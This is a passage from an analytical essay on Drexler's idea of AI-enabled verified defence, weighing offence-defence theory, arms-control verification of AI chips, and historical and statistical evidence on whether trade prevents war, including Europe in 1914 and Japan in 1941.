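Drexler recognises that states may miss or reject the cooperative option because they think it technically impossible, because their institutions exist to win contests, or because they fear being cheated. His remedy is "coercive cooperation", in which a state that sees the benefits of verified defence puts pressure on one that does not. He prefers warnings to threats, in Schelling's sense. The first state would warn that an uncontrolled race could destroy both countries. It would not have to create this danger, so the warning would be believable without any special commitment. Drexler expects some officials in the second country to agree already.

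Drexler also argues that if the second state understands the offer and still refuses, its refusal signals possible hostile intent, and military preparations by the first state become a natural response. But a state can have other reasons to refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The incomplete inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the American invasion of 2003. Drexler's rule would have led Washington to the same mistaken conclusion. Military preparations would also give the second state more reason to expect a bid for dominance, which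 raises $r$ and makes an agreement harder to sustain.

### Could a rival tell that the defences were defensive?

Drexler takes much of his reasoning from Jervis, whose two conditions for easing the security dilemma combine to produce four possible worlds.

| | States cannot tell defence from offence | States can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | The most dangerous world: arming for safety threatens others, and attacking early pays | Peaceful states can identify each other and get warning of aggression, but aggression can still succeed |
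| **Defence has the advantage** | The security dilemma persists, but both sides can often be safe at once | The safest world: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

Drexler thinks advanced AI could move states from the most dangerous of these worlds to the safest. This overstates how much the nuclear powers would gain, because they already have some of the benefits of the safer worlds. Jervis argued that second-strike forces have the same effect as a defensive advantage, because both sides can have them at once and neither then has a reason to strike first. When he wrote, the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Unless AI makes those forces vulnerable, verified defence would have to improve on an arrangement that is already fairly stable, though it could be catastrophic if it failed.

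Diplomats between the world wars spent a lot of time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate, joked that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you were looking at. Jervis thought the distinction was often possible. A purely defensive weapon, such as a fort, a fixed gun or a system that warns of an attack, can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive because they can only hit aircraft that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover the battlefield.

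Some of the things AI might build, such as hardened shelters, fixed sensors and software without exploitable flaws, would pass Jervis's test. Interceptor drones are more like Egypt's missiles, because they could fly above an advancing army, and an update could remove a range limit that existed only in software. Tools that find software vulnerabilities fail the test almost completely because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, they can help an attacker exploit the same flaws they help a defender repair.

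AI could also remove one of the main benefits Jervis expected from being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. He thought a peaceful state could keep modest defences because an aggressor would first have to build offensive weapons, which almost always took long enough for others to notice and respond. Drexler's plan depends on rapid manufacturing, which would shorten that warning time. Inspectors would then have to check factories, the AI systems that run them and stored designs, as well as deployed weapons.

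Even an obviously defensive force would not reassure offensive realists such as Mearsheimer. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes their view that inferring intentions from a state's choice of forces is "a doomed hope", because aggressors have an incentive to disguise themselves. Jervis partly agreed, conceding that a government whose forces look peaceful today can still change its aims later.

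### What happens as both sides build more

Drexler wants defenders to build far more than attackers, but greater scale might help defence even if both sides grew equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, represent the expected success of an attack as

$$E[S] = F(A, D),$$

where $A$ is what the attacker invests and $D$ is what the defender invests. Earlier writers often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just offset $1 million of defence, $6 million would offset $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this need not be true. A wall along half a border is of little use, because the attacker goes round it, while a wall twice as long may close the border entirely. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and the German invasion of 1940 took advantage of the gap.

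Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find the same proportion independently, and the defenders repair all those they find. If each side finds 10 per cent, attackers are left with about 9 usable flaws. At 50 per cent they have 25, at 90 per cent they have 9 again, and at 99 per cent they have about 1. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. These figures are not from Garfinkel and Dafoe, but they found the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. They suggested that AI could move conflicts along this curve by increasing the number of weapons states deploy and the number of flaws they discover.

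This is some of the best theoretical support for Drexler's optimism, but it does not apply to every weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the pattern might hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. An interceptor is used up when it fires, so an attacker can always send more missiles at the same city. Missile defence can also tolerate far fewer failures, since a shield that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 nuclear warheads would let ten through.

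The argument also depends on defenders actually making the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this objection when it applies the scaling result to organisations that lag behind in cybersecurity. A government might secure its military networks long before its hospitals and water companies had repaired theirs, and a rival could still coerce it by threatening those services.

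### A shield can protect an attacker

A further problem is that missile defence can help a state more when it attacks first than when it is attacked, because a shield too weak to stop a first strike may still stop most of the retaliation. Suppose a state has 90 interceptors, each certain to destroy one warhead, and its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival attacks first with all of them, 910 get through. If the state with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads, only 10 of the remaining 100 get through.

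This reasoning helped produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves largely undefended. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and they reduced this to one site in 1974. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Jervis regarded it as one of the rare agreements to restrict weapons useful for attack, although the weapons it restricted were built to shoot down missiles.

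Drexler proposes that both sides build their shields together, under verification. If both shields were perfect, neither side could threaten the other with nuclear weapons. But the transition would be dangerous. Jervis warned that a state which becomes invulnerable by outgrowing the others can use its safety to exploit them. A state that finished its shield six months before its rival would have that opportunity, and the rival would know this from the day construction began. Working missile shields would also remove the threat that nuclear-armed states with weak conventional forces rely on to deter invasion. These states would need defences against tanks and drones to be ready at the same time.

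### Checking without exposing secrets

Both sides would have to build up their defences at the same pace, and each would need proof of the other's progress. Drexler hopes to provide it through what he calls structured transparency, which means verifying agreed facts about a weapon while keeping other details secret. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed prototype instruments that did something similar for nuclear warheads. They could measure a sealed container and show only whether its contents met agreed criteria. No arms treaty has put them into routine use. States have used satellites and on-site inspections to verify agreements for decades, but these methods work best on large physical objects such as missiles.

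AI is much harder to inspect in this way. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips that would each carry a second processor to let others verify what the chip had done and would do. Existing open-source security designs such as OpenTitan might supply some of the components, but nobody has yet built the full system. Rivals would also have to be sure that neither had hidden a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ.

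They would also select one finished device in a thousand at random for detailed examination. If a proportion $p$ of devices is examined, the chance that at least one of $n$ compromised devices is among them is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If random testing has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting each compromised chip, it has a 63 per cent chance of detecting at least one in a group of 1,000, but less than a 10 per cent chance in a group of 100. Random testing is therefore more useful against a large secret project than against a small theft, and Aarne and Petrie note that copying a powerful model out of the system might require only one compromised device. They would therefore add cameras, resident inspectors and independent tests of every security processor. A state could still avoid these checks by hoarding ordinary chips, so an agreement would need to track those too.

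Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. A public promise would be convincing only if breaking it would harm the United States more than domination would benefit it. Spending money to show good faith would not help either, because an aggressive government would have at least as much reason to pay for the chance to dominate later. Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make domination impossible or harmful to the United States itself.

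One option is escrow, in which the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Another is automatic degradation, in which launching a first strike would, for instance, cut the power to the attacker's own crucial military data centres. A third, from Drexler's 1987 work, is "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that prevent or limit their offensive use. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large share of the arsenal and neither side could make them misidentify the attacker. Each government might even push for criteria that it secretly knew how to get around. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be easier to agree on, since a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location.

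They call all three options speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them now. Several of their other proposals could start sooner, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. But developers still cannot make AI systems reliably follow such documents, and foreign governments could not easily confirm that a hidden system followed them.

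### When inspection helps an attacker

Verification can fail even if the technology works. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must meet two requirements that often conflict. It must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, and it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or to arm. If $\tau$ is the chance that inspectors detect cheating, an agreement that relies on inspection is possible only when

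$$\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau},$$

where $\underline{\tau}$ is the lowest level that deters cheating and $\overline{\tau}$ is the highest that is safe for the inspected state. For example, if inspectors need a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but access good enough for 40 per cent would already expose the location of vital weapons, the two sides cannot agree. In their model, if inspection carried no such danger, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

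Their historical cases mostly fit this account. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for general arms limits because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. The superpowers accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where both thought the exposure was tolerable.

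By these standards, advanced AI looks like a difficult case. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce, easily mistaken for civilian ones, or located near other secrets. Large data centres are visible from above, but the software inside them is easy to copy and could design medicines or weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma in which states want to limit military uses of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones. To confirm that a defensive system is good enough to protect its owner but cannot support an attack, a rival's inspectors would also need to know how it works, and they might learn how to defeat it.

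AI tools could ease the conflict between verification and secrecy in two ways. Better analysis of satellite images and intercepted signals would let states check more without entering each other's territory, much as improved monitoring made the first strategic arms agreements possible. Automated inspectors could examine a whole site, answer one agreed question and erase everything else, which would make violations easier to detect while revealing little that an attacker could use. Drexler thinks such systems could be imperfect at first and gain trust over time, with different AI systems checking one another's work.

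But AI would also make leaked information more dangerous, since a system able to find weapons from scattered clues would extract more information from every inspection. And if AI made secret rearmament faster, inspectors would need a higher detection rate to deter cheating. The overall effect would depend on whether AI improved verification before it increased these risks, and on whether both governments would let a machine that neither fully controlled into their most sensitive sites.

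## War between trading partners: Europe in 1914 and Japan in 1941

No two rivals have yet tried anything like Drexler's verified defences, so his hopes for them rest on theory. There is more historical evidence for testing his other claim, that states with a lot to gain from each other have less reason to fight. Rival states had trade to lose long before anyone imagined thousandfold growth, and in two famous cases they went to war anyway. In 1914 Germany fought countries that accounted for about a third of its foreign trade. In 1941 Japan attacked the country that had supplied most of its oil.

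### What Norman Angell claimed

Norman Angell, a British journalist, made the best-known case for peace through trade in *The Great Illusion* (1910). The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that he called war irrational, and thought governments risked it because they held naive beliefs about power and wealth. Many people wrongly remember him as declaring war impossible shortly before the First World War. After the First Balkan War began in 1912, he answered his critics in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*.

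Raiders could once carry off gold and cattle, but by 1910 much of a rich country's wealth consisted of working businesses and the credit that financed them. If a German army emptied the vaults of the Bank of England, Angell argued, the panic would also ruin German banks and merchants that depended on London. Annexing territory would not enrich the conqueror's citizens either, because the residents would still own their property. When Germany took Alsace from France in 1871, ordinary Germans did not get the Alsatians' farms. Angell also noted that Belgium's 3 per cent bonds were priced at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors evidently did not think a large army made their money safer.

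The outbreak of war in 1914 does not by itself show that he was wrong. Evidence that conquerors profited, or that leaders understood how much they would lose and fought anyway, would count against him.

### What the enemies of 1914 had to lose

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, calculated what share of each country's foreign trade in 1913 was with each of the others. The pairs below were at war with each other by mid-August 1914.

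| Pair | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Germany and Britain | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Germany and France | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| Austria-Hungary and Britain | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Austria-Hungary and France | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Russia, Britain and France together accounted for 32 per cent of Germany's trade but only 11 per cent of Austria-Hungary's. Russia was the most exposed, with nearly half its trade at stake.

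Investment followed alliances more closely than trade did. French savers had put about a quarter of their foreign investments into Russia, France's ally. But financial ties also linked future enemies. German firms helped finance iron mines in the French district of Longwy-Briey, and German investors held about a fifth of the foreign capital in Russian companies. Lloyd's of London insured much of the German merchant fleet, and before the war it told a British government committee that it would have to pay if the Royal Navy sank those ships.

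British leaders expected a European war to ruin trade. On 23 July 1914 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned the Austrian ambassador that a war among four great powers would end in the collapse of European credit and industry. Eleven days later he argued for intervention in Parliament, saying that Britain would suffer "but little more" by fighting than by standing aside, because its customers on the Continent would stop trading either way. Trade therefore gave Britain much less reason to stay out of a war that others had begun than to prevent one.

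Planners in Berlin expected Britain to blockade German ports and ignore the rights of neutral ships, so they prepared to fight with hardly any foreign trade. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had nevertheless changed the invasion plan to spare the Netherlands, hoping the country would serve as a "windpipe" for imports. The government worried more about Russia, which was due to complete a large rearmament programme in 1917. It also hoped that firm German support for Austria-Hungary would frighten Russia into staying out.

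Trade gave ministers in Vienna little reason not to attack Serbia. In 1906, after Serbia formed a customs union with Bulgaria and bought more from France, Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock. Serbia found other buyers, and its trade with Austria-Hungary fell sharply. When the ministers met on 7 July 1914, they argued mainly about whether to attack at once or make demands first, and about what Russia would do.

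The Conversation's *Four things we get wrong about World War I* argues that the powers went to war with a good deal of foresight and calculation, rather than stumbling into it as is popularly believed. Leaders may have underestimated how bad the war would be, but they did not think it would be good for business. This counts against Angell, who had hoped that governments would stop risking war once they understood its economics.

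War also does not always end trade between enemies. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (Grinberg, 2021) challenges the usual assumption that it does, and argues that products differ in how quickly an enemy could turn the gains from trading them into military power. A government that expects to keep some of its trade has less to lose by fighting than Angell supposed.

### Why the war began in the east

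Most political scientists have treated 1914 as a failure of economic interdependence. Gartzke and Lupu object that one war cannot show whether trade made war less likely, so they looked at how European states had behaved in crises since 1871.

Countries that traded heavily with one another came close to war several times but backed away. Britain let France take territory from Siam, a British client, in 1893, and France withdrew from Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898. Germany gave way over Morocco after the crisis of 1905 and again in 1911, when French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, share prices fell, and German financiers pressed their government to ease tensions. Eastern European countries traded much less with one another, and their disputes led to wars in 1876, 1877, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913. The war of 1914 also began there, with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia.

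Gartzke and Lupu blame alliances for the spread of the First World War. Germany and Russia had held back from supporting their allies in several Balkan crises, and the allies had begun to doubt them. By 1914 both had made firmer commitments, which in effect let Austria-Hungary and Serbia decide whether Germany and Russia would go to war. Germany and Russia also each thought they could safely stand firm because the other had so much to lose that it would back down.

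This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. As an invented example, suppose a state gains 10 if it stands firm and its rival gives way, loses 10 if it gives way and its rival stands firm, and gains or loses nothing if both give way. If each side would lose 50 in a war, standing firm is the better choice only when the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to give way. If trade raises the loss from war to 100, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, so each side should be more careful. But each also knows that its rival has more to lose. If both conclude that the other is 95 per cent likely to give way, both stand firm and they go to war. Drexler's thousandfold gain could have the same effect, because a government might press a rival harder if it knew the rival had so much to lose.

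Russia fits Gartzke and Lupu's account poorly. They place it in both groups of countries, so its peaceful disputes with Britain count in favour of trade, while its war with Turkey counts as a war between less connected states. It was also the most dependent country in the table above, yet it mobilised before Germany did. The stakes may explain the western crises just as well as trade does. France could give up Fashoda and remain a great power, while Austria-Hungary's leaders feared that Serbian nationalism would break up their empire. Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they cannot prove economic interests kept the peace. They doubt that the documents would settle the question, because leaders who back down to protect trade may give other reasons.

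In *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, the historian William Mulligan (2026) argues that interdependence restrained states from war but moved their rivalry into trade and finance, where some of them lost. In an earlier article, he and Jack Levy named Austria-Hungary and Russia as losers that tried to compensate with military power. If this is right, other countries' success in trade helped push Austria-Hungary towards force. Growth from AI might similarly push states that have large armies but get little of the new wealth.

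### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that trade seems to keep the peace in some periods and not in others because leaders act on what they expect to happen to trade. In this account, a state that depends on trade and expects it to continue has a strong reason to avoid war. If it expects its partners to cut it off, it may fight to secure what it needs before it grows weaker.

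In a debate about the book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), Copeland illustrated his reasoning with two states that each start with a national output of 100. He measures a state's dependence by adding what it gains from trade to what it would lose, relative to its starting output, if trade later stopped. Liberals usually count only the gain, and realists only the loss. Trade raises state Y's output to 110, but Y comes to specialise in certain products, so its output would fall to 85 without trade, and its dependence is 25. State X gains 7 from trade and would fall to 95 without it, so its dependence is 12.

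His example can be extended to show when each state would prefer war. If $p$ is the probability that trade continues, peace gives Y an expected output of

$$85 + 25p$$

and gives X an expected output of

$$95 + 12p.$$

Suppose each believes that a war would leave it with 95. Y then does better by fighting if $p$ is below 40 per cent, while X never does better by fighting. Y therefore has more reason than X to keep the peace when trade seems secure, but also more reason to go to war when trade seems likely to end.

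Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objected that Y could rebuild its old industries after a cut-off and return to 100. Copeland replied that Y's rivals might meanwhile have grown to 120 or 130. His argument thus depends on the realist assumption that leaders care about their power relative to others. He also assumes that they care only about security.

Copeland applies the theory to Germany before 1914. Germany traded heavily, but he argues that it increasingly expected other powers to shut it out. Tariffs between Germany and Russia had been rising, and their trade treaty was due to expire in 1917, which supports his argument. German officials drew up a plan for a German-led customs union in central Europe in September 1914, but the war had already cut off much of Germany's trade by then, so the plan is poor evidence of why they had gone to war in July.

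Historians have argued much more about Germany's fear of the Russian army. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war, begun to stop a rival from growing stronger, but he finds similar thinking in Russia and France. Copeland answers that only Germany preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia. Stephen Schuker, a third contributor, objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, thought their fears were not unreasonable. Whoever is right, Germany would still have faced a stronger Russian army in 1917 even if it had been confident of its export markets. Fear of losing trade may have made German leaders more pessimistic, but it is hard to show that it caused the war.

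### Japan and American oil

Japan in 1941 fits the theory much better. It produced very little oil and bought roughly 80 per cent of its supply from the United States, which opposed Japan's war in China.

The United States restricted trade with Japan in stages, mostly in response to Japanese advances. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty, which lapsed in January 1940. In July 1940 it began to restrict exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal. That September, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it announced an embargo on all scrap iron and steel. Ordinary oil still reached Japan until July 1941, when Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt then froze Japanese assets, and American officials refused to release the money Japan needed to pay for oil. By August the freeze had become a complete embargo,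 though historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended this. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps, which also cut off oil from the Dutch East Indies.

Japan had perhaps two years' supply of oil in storage, and less if it fought a major war. In October the chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, told other leaders that the navy was using 400 tons an hour. The United States was also building warships far faster than Japan, and Japanese planners estimated that their fleet would fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in late 1941 to only 30 per cent by 1944. At a conference with the emperor on 5 November, the prime minister, Tōjō Hideki, said he feared that Japan would be a "third-class nation" in two or three years if it waited. Japan tried three times to get the sanctions relaxed, and according to Copeland it turned decisively to war only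 in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent.

Theories about rising powers usually predict that the leading state will attack to stop a rival from overtaking it. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2014) offers a model to explain why Japan attacked instead. A state that is catching up may start a war if it depends on strategic imports that the leader could blockade. Growth would eventually make such a state stronger, but only if the leader let it keep importing.

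Shea objected that if leaders act on what they expect, Japan should have attacked before the embargo, not after it. Copeland replied that governments usually try to restore trade by diplomacy first, as Japan did. Shea also noted that the embargo made Japan more cautious towards the Soviet Union, as liberals would predict when one state uses trade to signal its resolve. Copeland agreed that a deal with Washington would probably have led to a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union, and he thinks Roosevelt kept the sanctions partly to prevent one. On Copeland's account, then, restoring the oil supply would have changed whom Japan fought but would not necessarily have prevented a war.

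The theory also does not explain Japan's ambitions. The United States cut off oil exports to Japan because of Japan's conquests, and might have resumed them if Japan had given up the conquered territory. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, observed that political assassinations had helped to produce an unusually uncompromising group of leaders. Many of them thought Japan would probably lose a war, but they preferred that risk to giving up Japan's place among the great powers. Other leaders facing the same embargo might have withdrawn from China. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, raise the related objection that Copeland does not explain how expectations about trade arise from objective features of the international system.

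Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991 and found that his theory at least partly explained 65 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent for the liberal argument. Fordham objected that he had selected periods that ended in crises or wars. If trade helped keep the United States and Britain at peace after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96, for example, the count would not include that success. The 7 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often trade prevents war.

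Despite these objections, the Japanese case matters for Drexler's proposal. A share of the wealth from AI would restrain a government only while it expected the share to continue. If a government depended on a rival for AI systems or components and expected to be cut off, that dependence could itself give it a reason to fight.

### Whether conquest pays

Angell's premise that nobody can profit by conquering a modern economy was wrong in an important respect. Peter Liberman found in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a sufficiently ruthless occupier could extract a great deal from an industrial society. The occupations he studied included German rule in western Europe during the Second World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, and Soviet rule in eastern Europe.

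After the armistice of 1940, for example, Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day, supposedly for the cost of the occupation, at an exchange rate that greatly overvalued the German currency. The French government raised the money through taxes, borrowing and printing francs, and the Germans spent it on French goods. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White later estimated that these payments came to more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942 and more than half in 1943. Germany left most French owners in place and took much of what they produced, whereas Angell had thought that an invader must either leave property alone and gain nothing, or seize it and destroy its value.

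Liberman argued that modern economies are in some ways easier to exploit than older ones, because they produce far more than their people need to survive and an occupier can use their railways, telephones and government offices to control the population. Resistance did not always prevent exploitation. Ruhr workers refused to cooperate with the occupiers for most of 1923, but the German government called off the resistance in September, and Liberman judged that the occupation eventually made a profit.

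These gains do not account for the lives and resources spent winning the war. France fell in six weeks, so conquering it took unusually little of either, and Germany's wider war ended in ruin. Liberman's evidence therefore supports Angell's critics most clearly where an aggressor can win quickly and keep what it has taken. The profits of occupation would hardly matter against a state able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

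Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* (2005) that the richest economies had changed since the occupations Liberman studied. Multinational firms now spread production across many countries, so an invader might capture a factory without the foreign parts, designs and customers that made it valuable. Advanced economies also depend on skilled people, who are less inventive under an occupier's controls, and on foreign investors, who can take their money elsewhere. Brooks applied this argument to conflicts among advanced countries and did not claim that conquest had become unprofitable in poorer ones.

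Advanced AI could weaken Brooks's point about skilled people. Skilled workers can strike or emigrate, but an invader that captured automated laboratories and factories intact might need much less cooperation from the population. It would still need replacement chips and chipmaking machines, which now come from a few companies in several countries. But if a state could use AI to make nearly everything it needed at home, its industries would be worth more to an invader, and it would also lose less trade if it went to war itself.

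## What statistical studies of trade and war have found

Since about 1980, political scientists and economists have studied records of thousands of pairs of countries to learn how often trade has kept the peace, which the wars of 1914 and 1941 cannot show. Most have found that trade makes conflict less likely, but some have found that it has no effect or makes conflict more likely.

### Pairs of countries, year by year

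Most of these studies treat two countries in one year, such as France and Germany in 1960, as a single observation. They record whether the pair had a militarised dispute that year, meaning that one country threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They also record trade between the two as a share of each country's gross domestic product (GDP). A statistical model then estimates how the chance of a dispute varies with trade among pairs that are alike in distance, alliances, relative power and type of government.

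Trade between two countries usually matters more to one than to the other. If a country with a GDP of $100 billion trades $5 billion a year with a country whose GDP is $1 trillion, that trade equals 5 per cent of the first country's GDP and 0.5 per cent of the second's. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, the best-known defenders of the view that trade reduces conflict, use the lower figure because they reason that the state with less to lose is freer to use force.

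Few of the disputes are wars. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) examined 536,381 of these observations from 1950 to 2000. Only 2,390 of them, or 0.45 per cent, involved a display of force, a use of force or a war, and only 453 involved a war. The number of separate wars is smaller still, because a war between two coalitions counts once for every pair of enemies. The findings therefore come mostly from blockades, border violations and troop movements. They apply to war between nuclear powers only if such a war would have the same causes.

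### How researchers reached opposite results

*The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett 1997) found that from 1950 to 1985 there were fewer disputes between countries that depended on trade with each other. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett 1999) found the same for 1885 to 1992. The later paper's title refers to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1795 that republican government, trade and international law could together bring lasting peace.

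In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) report estimates from their book of the same year. Two countries were 43 per cent less likely than a typical pair to have a dispute if both depended on their trade with each other, and 33 per cent less likely if the less democratic of the two was considerably more democratic than usual. *The Kantian Peace* puts the baseline risk of a dispute at 3.1 per cent a year, which a 43 per cent reduction would lower to about 1.8 per cent. Other researchers have mostly agreed. According to Oneal and Russett, an independent assessment by Bennett and Stam found a significant link between trade and peace in nine of its twelve tests.

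Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the reverse. Her data covered 1870 to 1938 and included 14,341 observations, 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate interdependence made disputes less likely, but extensive interdependence made them more likely. She found no effect on wars, but with only 14 wars in the data, she could have detected only a very large effect. Her 2002 book *The Liberal Illusion* extended the data to 1992 and again found that trade was more often associated with conflict than with peace.

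Much of this disagreement comes from how the two sides measure trade. Oneal and Russett divide the trade between countries $i$ and $j$ by a country's GDP, while Barbieri divides it by that country's total trade. If $T_{ij}$ is the trade between them, $T_i$ is all of country $i$'s trade and $Y_i$ is its GDP, then

$$\frac{T_{ij}}{Y_i} = \frac{T_{ij}}{T_i} \times \frac{T_i}{Y_i}.$$

Oneal and Russett's measure is therefore Barbieri's multiplied by the country's total trade as a share of GDP. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 100. The first has total trade of 10, half of it with a rival, and the second has total trade of 80, a tenth of it with the same rival. The first country is much more dependent on the rival by Barbieri's measure (50 per cent against 10), but the second is more dependent by Oneal and Russett's (8 per cent against 5).

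Erik Gartzke and Quan Li used this relationship to explain the conflicting results. *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict* accepts part of their explanation but disputes their view that a high trade share shows a country is cut off from the world economy. It may only show that the country has switched from one partner to another. Openness may also be a proxy for country size, since large countries tend to trade a smaller part of their output. For testing the argument that war is too expensive for trading partners, measuring trade against GDP seems better than measuring it against total trade, because a country that trades very little does not lose much when it loses half of that trade.

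Results can also depend on which pairs of states a study includes. Bolivia and Nepal hardly trade and never fight, and thousands of pairs like them can hide a link between trade and peace. Many researchers therefore use only "politically relevant" pairs, usually neighbours and pairs that include a major power. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, applied their critics' methods to data for 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduced conflict. They later reported that this result held across several samples and statistical methods.

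Some of the most important pairs of countries are missing from the data. *The Kantian Peace* leaves out most of the enemies in the Korean, Vietnam and Arab-Israeli wars, because figures for their trade or GDP do not exist. Oneal and Russett think this biases their results against trade, since most of these enemies did not trade with each other. They also had to leave out communist countries that traded with each other and seldom fought. For the years before the Second World War, they had trade figures for only 61 per cent of pairs, even after filling some gaps with estimates.

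### Does trade cause peace, or peace cause trade?

Companies avoid countries that may soon be at war with their own, and governments restrict sales to likely enemies. Trading partners could therefore be peaceful even if trade did nothing to restrain them. Martin and colleagues estimated that a conflict cuts trade between the countries fighting it by more than 35 per cent, and that trade takes about 17 years to return to normal. Russett and Oneal had put the reduction at 8 per cent in their book.

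Trade may also fall before the fighting starts. When Martin and colleagues measured each country's imports relative to its imports from the United States, trade between future enemies was about 12 per cent below normal three years before a conflict and 25 per cent below normal one year before. The decline was no longer significant when they used imports from Switzerland instead. If traders foresee conflict, low trade can precede a dispute without causing it.

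In 1998, Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker tried to separate cause from effect by controlling for how long each pair of states had been at peace, and the link between trade and peace disappeared. Oneal and Russett objected that if trade keeps countries at peace, a long peace is partly the result of trade, so controlling for it removes some of the effect being measured. But if a long peace encourages trade, Beck and his colleagues were right to control for it. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the length of the peace alone.

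Oneal and Russett tested whether past trade helps to predict disputes once past disputes are taken into account. Using data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states, they found that it does, especially for disputes in which soldiers died. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but traders who foresee a dispute could cut back beforehand, which would also make past trade a predictor of disputes.

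Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny's *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004) estimated the effects of conflict on trade and of trade on conflict at the same time, and found only that conflict affected trade. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that this study and a similar one had not properly accounted for the size of countries and the distance between them. Neighbours trade more than distant countries do, but they also have more to quarrel about, so a model that ignores distance wrongly attributes some of their quarrels to trade. After accounting for size and distance, *Trade Does Promote Peace* found that trade reduced conflict in the same data.

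A stricter test compares each pair of countries only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as geography or an old hatred. *The Kantian Peace* still found that trade had a peaceful effect under this test, although the test discarded 129,092 observations of pairs that never had a dispute, leaving 20,289. In similar tests by Martin and colleagues on data for 1950 to 2000, the peaceful effect of trade between two countries disappeared. They attribute this to poor trade statistics for hostile pairs. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is still weaker than the 43 per cent figure suggests.

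### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues also have a theory of why world trade can grow without making wars rarer. It starts with two countries disputing how to divide the benefits of peace. Both would do better overall by settling, but each knows more than the other about how it would fare in a war. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its prospects, because a country that seems ready to fight can demand a better deal. If both exaggerate too much, the talks fail.

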